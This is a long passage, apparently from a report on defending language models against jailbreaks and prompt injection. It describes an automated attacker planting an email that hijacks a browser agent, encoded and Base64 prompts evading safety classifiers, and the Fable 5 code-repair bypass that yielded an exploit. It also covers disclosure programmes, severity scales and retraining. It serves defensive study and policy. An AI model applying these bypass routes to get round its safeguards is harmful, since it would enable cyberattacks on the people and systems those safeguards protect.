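The attacking model proposes an instruction that could be hidden in a web page or email. A simulator then tests the browser agent on this instruction and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise the instruction, and repeats this several times before producing a final version. OpenAI trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, because an attack may need many steps before anyone can tell whether it has worked. The record gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers,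 who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

In one example, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. Other attacks took tens or even hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

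One new class of attacks led to a security update in December 2025. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the new version to all Atlas users. The records also showed ways to improve monitoring and the safety instructions the agent receives. If OpenAI sees an attack in live traffic, it can feed the technique into the same loop and look for related techniques.

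This shortens the time between discovery and repair, and in the best case discovery comes before any real attack. But OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to judge how much safer users became. The attacking model searches only for the harmful outcomes its trainers chose to reward, and a simulator may leave out a website or connected tool that matters in practice. Training against an automated attacker can also leave gaps, as it did in the *CHASE* experiments. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

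### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Live traffic contains far too many requests for people to read. Novelty detection selects the ones that look least like anything the defender has seen before. The defender scores each request by its distance from known data, flags those above a threshold, groups similar flagged requests, and has a person decide what each group is.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a safety classifier that automates the first two steps and then updates itself. They worked with Transurban, a toll road operator whose Australian customers can ask a language model questions. Transurban's engineers had found that existing classifiers didn't adapt to new attacks. In a preliminary test, LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used safety classifier, caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts. It caught 50% when the researchers wrapped the same prompts in a template, 20%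 when they put them into computer code and 12% when they encoded them in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

AdaptiveGuard trains GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, using 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe examples in ordinary language. It also shows the model 17,176 jailbreaks, without teaching it to classify them, so that the model learns to separate ordinary prompts from unusual ones. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card.

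To score a new prompt x, the system takes f(x), a list of numbers from the model's second-to-last layer. It compares these with μ_safe and μ_unsafe, the average lists for the safe and unsafe training prompts:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)], where c is either "safe" or "unsafe".

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix Σ records how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together, so a difference counts for more when it is unusual. For example, if one number typically varies by 10 and another by 1, independently of each other, a difference of 5 is half the typical variation for the first number and five times the typical variation for the second. The prompt's novelty score is the smaller of its two distances.

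The researchers set the threshold so that 99% of the ordinary training prompts fell below it. They then tested the system on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. Recall was 95.5% and precision 96.8%, giving an F1 score of 96.1%, the highest among the four scoring methods they compared. These figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the threshold was meant to flag only 1%. New ordinary prompts therefore already looked somewhat less familiar to the system than the training prompts did.

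The precision is also high partly because more than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, whereas very few requests to a real assistant are. The last column below applies the same error rates to a hypothetical day with 100,000 requests.

| | Test by Yang and colleagues | Invented day of live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 954 | 99,900 |
| Jailbreaks | 1,050 | 100 |
| Ordinary prompts flagged | about 33 | about 3,500 |
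| Jailbreaks flagged | about 1,000 | about 95 |
| Share of flags that are jailbreaks | 97% | about 3% |

Grouping similar requests makes such a list manageable. If the 3,600 flagged requests fall into 60 groups, a reviewer can read five from each, or 300 in all. One group may come from customers asking about a new product, and another from people writing in a language that was rare in the training data. A group of encoded requests from newly opened accounts deserves a closer look. But grouping can hide a rare attack. If only one person is using it, the single flagged request may fit no group and go unread.

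AdaptiveGuard skips grouping and human confirmation. Each flagged prompt immediately triggers a small update using LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small number of added parameters. When tested on 50 jailbreaks of each type that were kept out of the updates, the system reached its best detection rate after a median of 2 updates, compared with 4 for LlamaGuard. The slowest type took 38 updates. Both systems adapted more slowly to prompts encoded in Base64 and prompts translated into Zulu.

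The updates had little effect on the classifier's performance on ordinary prompts. Its median F1 score on them moved by no more than 0.4% during the updates and was 85% afterwards, compared with 80% when all the parameters were retrained instead. In another test, the researchers updated a single classifier on all ten attack types in sequence, and it blocked every test jailbreak of each type. But they tested each type just after training on it, so the results don't show whether the classifier still blocked the first type after training on the tenth.

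The experiments also avoided the main danger of automatic updating, which is learning from false alarms. Yang and colleagues updated the classifier only on prompts that they knew to be jailbreaks and that it had correctly flagged. If it were updated on every prompt it flagged, 97% of the updates on the invented day above would come from ordinary prompts. The system could then learn to treat these as unsafe and start blocking the customers with the new product. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending odd but harmless requests. The results support using novelty detection to choose which prompts people review, but give much less support for using it to replace their judgement.

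The ten attack types may also have been less new than they appear. The classifier had already learned to recognise unusual prompts by training on thousands of other jailbreaks, and some of those jailbreaks may have resembled the test attacks.

### Harmful requests in ordinary wording

A novelty detector measures how unusual an input is, not how harmful it is. A request written in code lies far from both of AdaptiveGuard's averages, so the system flags it. But a harmful request that reads like everyday work may lie close to the average for safe prompts. Its novelty score is then low, and the classifier labels it safe. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because to catch this request the system would also have to flag a large share of harmless ones.

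Some of the attacks described earlier probably differ in this way. A harmful request written in verse looks odd beside ordinary customer questions, but one written in the past tense looks much like any question about history.

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 is a harder case. According to The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, the bypass behind the US export controls was a three-word request to repair some code. Its source was Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the paper describing the bypass. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes an argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model unable to answer them would be worse at fixing bugs. On this view, a detector had little to find, since thousands of programmers send the same words every day. The government evidently thought the resulting capability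 was dangerous however the request was worded.

To find misuse of this kind, a defender has to examine more than the prompt. The model's answer may contain a working attack, for example, or one account may submit code from dozens of organisations it has no visible connection with. Even then, people first have to agree on what counts as harm, because a distance score cannot determine that.

### Getting a report to the developer

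People outside the company discover many of the new attacks, so it matters whether they can report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) surveyed the available channels in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both have a stake in the matter.

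| Channel | Jailbreaks accepted | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Yes, from accepted participants | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Yes, from anyone, for Fable 5 | Unpaid; no non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's main bug bounty | No | Refers jailbreak reports to an email address |
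| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI vulnerability programmes, where they exist | No | Cover conventional security flaws |

Bug bounties that accept jailbreaks can still exclude many of them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of a classifier system that screened for information about weapons of mass destruction. Jailbreaks that were not universal, or that concerned other subjects, did not qualify.

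The non-disclosure terms are the main point of dispute. Some secrecy is useful, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak as harder to obtain if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. But the terms of Anthropic's bounty forbid participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, outputs and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and that these terms don't clearly allow the finder to warn the other companies. They propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set waiting period has passed.

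Anthropic's cyber programme is close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. It launched on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, when Anthropic made Fable 5 available again in July 2026. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure explains why cybersecurity got an open channel while biological and chemical weapons did not.

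Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google instead offers a feedback button in its products, but users get no acknowledgement and no space to explain a method. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, asks for reports of model problems by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

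There may be a legal reason for such silence, since a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the company for negligence. The definition of robustness in the first section creates a similar incentive if the grace period starts only when the company confirms an attack, because the company can delay the deadline by leaving a report unread. Starting the grace period on the day the report arrives would remove that incentive.

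Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected developer at once. They base the proposal on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated repairs of ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though developers still have to respond to them.

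An attack may still work after a company has received a report of it and marked it as resolved. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), the security researcher Dave Kuszmar described seven jailbreaks that worked on nearly all major language models. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), Claude was vulnerable to two of them, and Anthropic marked both as resolved after he reported them. In December 2026, he complained that exactly the same prompts for one of the two, called Inception, had still worked when he tried them again shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, and that the company hadn't answered his messages. Inception places one fictional scenario inside another, and CERT/CC had listed it as affecting models from eight companies, including Claude.

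This is Kuszmar's account, and the failure could have several causes. Anthropic may have fixed one model and released another without the fix, or decided that the answers were too minor to block. In the terms it published in May 2026 for its main bug bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days. Jailbreaks fall outside that programme, so it is unclear whether the promise covers reports sent to the separate email address. A developer can catch a missing fix by keeping every reported attack and retesting it on each new model. If it decides not to fix something, it can tell the person who reported it instead of marking the report as resolved.

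## Judging severity and choosing the first response

A team that receives a credible report has to decide how serious the attack is before it knows how to fix the vulnerability. If the team underestimates the attack, people may use it to do harm while the fix waits, but overestimating it may lead the team to block or withdraw a system that many people use harmlessly. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the severity of one bypass of Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline for almost three weeks.

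### The order of triage

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS published while Fable 5 was offline, proposes a process for such cases. Government officials would reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, assess the risk, inform other agencies and decide what to disclose. A developer's own team can follow much the same order.

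The team should first reproduce the attack, because some reports are wrong. In the claim against Fable 5 described earlier, some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5. The team should test the deployed system with every layer of defence switched on, because a prompt that works on the model alone may still be blocked by the classifier in front of it. It should also repeat the attack and count the successes. An attack that works once in 200 tries takes the attacker time and produces 199 failed attempts that monitoring could detect.

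To find out how widely the attack works, the team varies the wording, subject and length of the conversation and checks which versions still succeed. This can take days. CNAS cites Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which says that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, took hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer agent tasks. A team that had settled on a severity score after the first few hours would have missed the agent tasks.

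Next, the team gives the same task to weaker models and to rival ones. If those models do it equally well, the attack has given attackers little that they didn't already have. The testers should record whether a rival model did the task when asked plainly or only after a jailbreak, because anyone can make a plain request. They also need harder tasks than the ones in the report. If the reported tasks are easy, every model will manage them, and the comparison won't show what the attack makes possible on difficult ones.

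The team can then score the attack and choose how to contain it. Scoring before containing suits most reports, but it is too slow for the most serious ones. If a single successful attack could be catastrophic, the team should contain it as soon as they have reproduced it, and finish the assessment afterwards. Anthropic has promised something similar for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that people are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

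### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 became available again in July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks. It developed the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving cyberdefenders access to its strongest models. The scale covers only cybersecurity and has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

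Four axes determine the level.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
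| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that is simple to use but produces mostly wrong leads would score high on ease but lower on capability gain, because the attacker would still need an expert to pick out the leads that work.

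Scoring starts with capability gain. If that is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the reviewers add up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. They may raise this level but not lower it. The draft gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- the jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical new vulnerability in widely used software
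- it exploits a basic ability of the model, so a repair will take a long time
- attackers could combine it with other unrepaired problems to do much more damage.

The one-way rule limits how far a developer can understate a problem with its own product. This limit is weak if the developer also assigns the four scores, since it can reach a lower severity level by scoring an axis more leniently.

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in logging software that many other programs use, which became public in December 2021. It imagines that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, and asks how severe this would be at different times. The scores in the table below are invented, and each axis runs from 0 to 4.

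| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Can other tools find Log4Shell? | No | Yes, every scanner can |
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 2 | Not scored |
| Result | Total of 9, giving a provisional level | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both columns. In 2021 it would have given an attacker a way into a vast number of computers that nobody knew to protect, while today it would repeat public knowledge. The 2021 column also shows why the draft lets reviewers raise a level. This jailbreak finds only one vulnerability and scores zero for breadth, but the vulnerability is so serious that the total understates the danger.

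A team has to date its severity scores and revisit them. A jailbreak can become less severe without any repair, as public tools come to offer the same capabilities. It can also suddenly become more severe if someone publishes a technique that a trusted reporter had kept confidential.

If severity is measured by how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, a jailbreak may score zero once several companies' models have the same dangerous ability, however much harm that ability can do. What counts as an existing tool is also debatable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 per model, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 withstood the same treatment. If an attacker can jailbreak a rival model that cheaply, its abilities are arguably among the attacker's existing tools, and a jailbreak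 of Fable 5 adds less to them. Developers could then lower their severity scores by pointing to competitors' weak safeguards.

Adding the scores also hides differences that matter for the response. Suppose again that every axis runs from 0 to 4. A public, effortless jailbreak that offers a small gain on a few tasks might score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help on many tasks but is hard to find and use might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 1, which is also 10. The team needs to block the public one quickly. It has time to repair the hidden one thoroughly, though that one would do far more damage if it leaked. A team should therefore record the four scores alongside the level.

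### Other scales and the case against scoring

The four axes that CNAS proposes overlap with Anthropic's without matching them.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Nearest axis in Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across domains | Breadth, within cybersecurity only |
| Depth | Whether it works in a single exchange, a long conversation, or a long task carried out by an agent | None |
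| Unlocks | How dangerous the content is, and whether people could already get it | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability and part of ease of weaponisation |

Anthropic's draft lacks a separate measure of depth. A jailbreak that yields one answer leaves most of the work to the attacker, but one that holds through a long agent task may let the model carry out the attack itself. The draft's axis for ease of weaponisation captures some of this, since scores rise when the model does more of the work. CNAS's axes also suit chemical and biological weapons, which the cyber scale can't rate. But CNAS describes its axes in words and gives no rule for combining them into one rating, so two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about the response.

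Neither scheme counts how many companies' models an attack works on, although a team needs to know this to decide whom to warn. The bug bounty programme 0DIN does count it. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25·BV + 0.15·BM + 0.3·RT + 0.3·FD).

BV is the share of the tested vendors whose models are affected, and BM is the share of the tested models that are affected. The other two terms measure how well the jailbreak adapts to different subjects and how dangerous its outputs are. A jailbreak that works on every model from every vendor gets 4 points for spread alone, while one that works on only one of ten models from five vendors gets 0.65. The formula has no term for whether the outputs go beyond what existing tools provide, which determines whether Anthropic scores a jailbreak at all.

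The industry has kept working on a common scale. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed one in November. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that are close to three of the axes in the July draft. Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades.

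That model has a mixed record. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a newsletter article by a security practitioner, points out that a flaw's CVSS score doesn't depend on whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. Organisations nevertheless used CVSS for years to set repair deadlines. The US government's cybersecurity agency has now replaced it for that purpose with a decision framework that takes context into account.

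A jailbreak scale could go wrong in the same way. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an agent with access to a company's production systems. Anthropic's four axes don't capture this difference, so a company that builds on someone else's model can't adopt the developer's rating unchanged. Resilient Cyber suggests adding what the model can reach and what it can do unsupervised to the rating, but expects most organisations to skip this work, as most did with CVSS.

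The article also objects to developers running a scale that rates their own products, and favours giving it to an independent body such as OWASP, a security non-profit. Its author has a stake in this as a founding member of AIVSS, OWASP's competing project. The objection is still fair, because Anthropic's draft appeared just after a dispute in which the company had a strong interest in a low rating.

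### Ways to contain an attack

Containment is meant to limit the harm while the team works on a lasting repair.

| Measure | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary block on the reported technique | It affects few users and is easy to undo | It may miss variants |
| Fallback to a weaker model | People with harmless requests still get an answer | It doesn't help if the weaker model can do the same harm |
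| Identity checks | Vetted users can carry on with sensitive work | They are slow to set up and exclude legitimate users who can't prove who they are |
| Suspension | It stops variants that nobody has found yet | It stops all harmless use as well |

A temporary block suits a narrow attack, if the team has tried enough variants to be fairly sure the attack is narrow. Switching to a fallback model suits subjects where harmless and harmful requests look alike. The team can redirect a broad range of requests to that model because a false positive means a weaker answer instead of no answer. The team should also test the attack on the fallback model before relying on it.

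Identity checks are useful when the same request is legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic's example is penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. It expects to keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to known good actors. In biology, its Life Sciences Verification Program already gives professionals access to models with more permissive safeguards. But vetting has to be in place before an emergency, and it can fail. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach.

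Suspension is justified if the possible harm is extreme and the team can't yet tell how far the attack reaches. But it is also the measure that most harms innocent people, including those who use the system for defence. CNAS adds that if a jailbreak makes cyberattacks easier, the government can help the likely targets strengthen their own systems. This also protects them against attackers who use other models.

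### Fable 5 from release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

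Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model that week and found a way round its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read their paper, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with deliberate ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This may be the same thing Moussouris describes, since testing a repair often requires trying the exploit.

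According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, and on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

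Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a national security threat, with no details. At 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing export controls, which required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

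The bypass wasn't the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by the Washington Post that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The order is therefore a poor guide to how a government would treat the same bypass in a model from a developer it trusted.

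### Three views of how serious it was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's case the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating the public model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He argued that a bypass was serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Another source told Axios that there would have been no controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

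Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. As its main evidence, it reported that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It argued that no developer could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall it.

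Most outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that defenders find, repair and test flaws every day, and that the paper didn't describe a bypass. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports on an open letter, signed by dozens of practitioners, making similar arguments. The signatories also noted that Fable 5's guardrails were already so sensitive that security workers had joked about them on launch day. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so the letter adds little independent evidence about its contents. Anthropic had chosen to show her the paper, although she also serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was criticising.

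The outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous, judging by the public evidence, and the government published no technical analysis showing otherwise. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He also said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

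Yet the administration was worried about what the technique might unlock, and Anthropic's comparison only partly addresses that. Amazon's researchers used known vulnerabilities and ones they had planted, which other models could also find. A more important test would be whether asking Fable 5 for repairs gets it to reveal difficult vulnerabilities that only Mythos can find. If it did, the technique would be far more serious than it appeared from the report.

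Anthropic's draft scale came too late to settle the argument, but it shows that the two sides differed over capability gain. The technique would score near the top for ease of weaponisation, because it was a plain request to repair code, and for discoverability once the press had described it. Those scores count in full if there is any capability gain, however small, but if the gain is zero, as Anthropic's comparison suggests, they don't count and the rating is CJS-0. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the rating by more than one level.

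Anthropic's own rules also slightly support the administration's position. Its published categories treat fixing simple vulnerabilities as harmless, and finding ones that other models can find as low-risk. But they list exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, and the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Fable 5 arguably should have blocked the single exploit demonstration, even if the exploit was easy to get elsewhere.

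### The return, and what the new classifier fixed

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. Government officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer can offer that. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published the same month by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every possible prompt. The two sides could agree on a way to block the technique in Amazon's report.

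On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick setting out conditions. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

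Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. In the rest, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

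The 99% figure applies to one technique, and its reliability depends partly on how many attempts Anthropic made. It doesn't measure how often a different disguise would succeed, or the same idea applied to another task. Amazon's researchers had got round a ban on reviewing code by asking for something else that requires a review. Many ordinary programming jobs also require one, such as explaining code, translating it into another language or writing tests for it. If Anthropic blocked them all, programmers would lose much of what they use the model for.

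The block also achieves less because Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, a user who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same result. The new classifier is useful for the difficult vulnerabilities that Amazon's report didn't cover, where Fable 5 is better than Opus 4.8.

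Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Its list of uses that the classifiers should allow includes debugging and fixing simple vulnerabilities. In June, Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the behaviour, but her prediction about defenders was largely right. In July she was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

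A quick block of this kind is still a reasonable first response if the developer then replaces it with something more precise. Anthropic did this for biology on August 7, when it replaced the near-total block in place since launch with the retrained classifier described earlier. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut fallbacks to a weaker model by 85%, so a user who had 20 a week would now have about three.

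Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. The developers then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on it. Waiting for this work to finish would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

Anthropic based the July cybersecurity classifier on one reported technique and had to build it quickly, and the model stayed offline until it was ready. For the August biology update, the company could work through the whole subject while a broad block limited the risk. Patients, students and doctors got weaker answers under the block for the weeks that the model was online, but Anthropic had time to find out which of their questions were safe to answer.

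## Retraining a model on a new attack without losing the old defences

Blocking a reported technique does not make the model itself any harder to fool. For a lasting repair, the developer has to train the model to resist the attack. Researchers have studied this mainly with image classifiers, because a computer can generate as many attacked images as they need. A network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights. Training on a new attack changes those weights, so it can undo the protection against older attacks.

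### Starting again or building on the deployed model

The developer can train a new network from scratch on every attack in K(t), or fine-tune the deployed model, which means continuing its training for a short time. Dai and colleagues compared the two approaches in their 2025 paper on continual adaptive robustness, using CIFAR-10 and the four attacks from the first section: ℓ2, displacement, ℓ∞ and colour shifts. They tried three ways of training from scratch on all four attacks.

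| Training from scratch | Hours | Unaltered images | Average under attack | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks on every image, learning from the most damaging | 61.09 | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% |
| All attacks on every image, averaging the losses | 51.55 | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% |
| One random attack per batch | 13.15 | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% |

The first version gives the best union accuracy by nearly seven points, but the developer has to run all four attacks on every image.

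Fine-tuning takes much less time than training from scratch. In these experiments, initial training lasted up to 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and each update lasted 10. Dai and colleagues estimate that reaching a classifier that resisted all four attacks took about 17 hours with fine-tuning and 44 hours with training from scratch after each discovery. Training from scratch takes longer than 44 hours unless it uses the random version.

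### How much a model forgets

The simplest update trains the model on the newest attack and nothing else. The table follows one CIFAR-10 classifier through three such updates.

| Training so far | ℓ2 | Displacement | ℓ∞ | Colour | Union over known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 69.70% |
| then displacement | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 41.05% |
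| then ℓ∞ | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.95% |
| then colour | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |

By the end, the classifier was almost as vulnerable to displacement attacks as it had been before training on them. Its resistance to ℓ2 attacks fell by 24 points after the first update but recovered after the second, presumably because ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks both make small changes to pixel values. How much a model forgets therefore depends on what the old and new attacks have in common. Accuracy on unaltered images was 90.41% after the last update, close to its original level. A team that tested only unaltered images and the newest attack would have missed the lost resistance to displacement.

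A model can forget its defence against one attack when it is retrained on another, even if both attacks make the same kind of change. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, used FGSM, the one-step attack from the panda example, and PGD, which takes many small steps and usually does more damage. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on PGD and then on FGSM ended with 17.14% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42.56% for one trained on both together. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figures were 2.56% and 94.29%. Forgetting was generally milder when the weaker attack came first.

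### Choosing which attack to train on

A defender who still knows how an old attack works can generate new examples of it and include them in the retraining data, a method called replay. Dai and colleagues point out that this makes forgetting easier to manage here than in most machine learning, where the old data may be gone. The defender then has to decide which attack to use on which images.

One option is to run every known attack on each image and train on the most damaging result. This trains the model directly for union accuracy, but each update takes longer as the knowledge set grows. The three updates in the CIFAR-10 sequence took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours.

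Another option, which Dai and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Croce and Hein, is to use one attack per batch and choose it at random, favouring the attacks that the model currently handles worst. The probability of choosing attack P is

p(P) = err(P) / (sum of err(Q) over all attacks Q in K(t)),

where err(P) is a running average of the model's loss under attack P. Suppose the running errors for three attacks are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They add up to 1.5, so the probabilities are 0.3/1.5 = 0.20, 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 and 0.7/1.5 = 0.47. Out of 150 batches, the attacks would get about 30, 50 and 70. If training then lowers the third error to 0.4, the total becomes 1.2 and the probabilities change to 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33. The second attack now gets the most attention.

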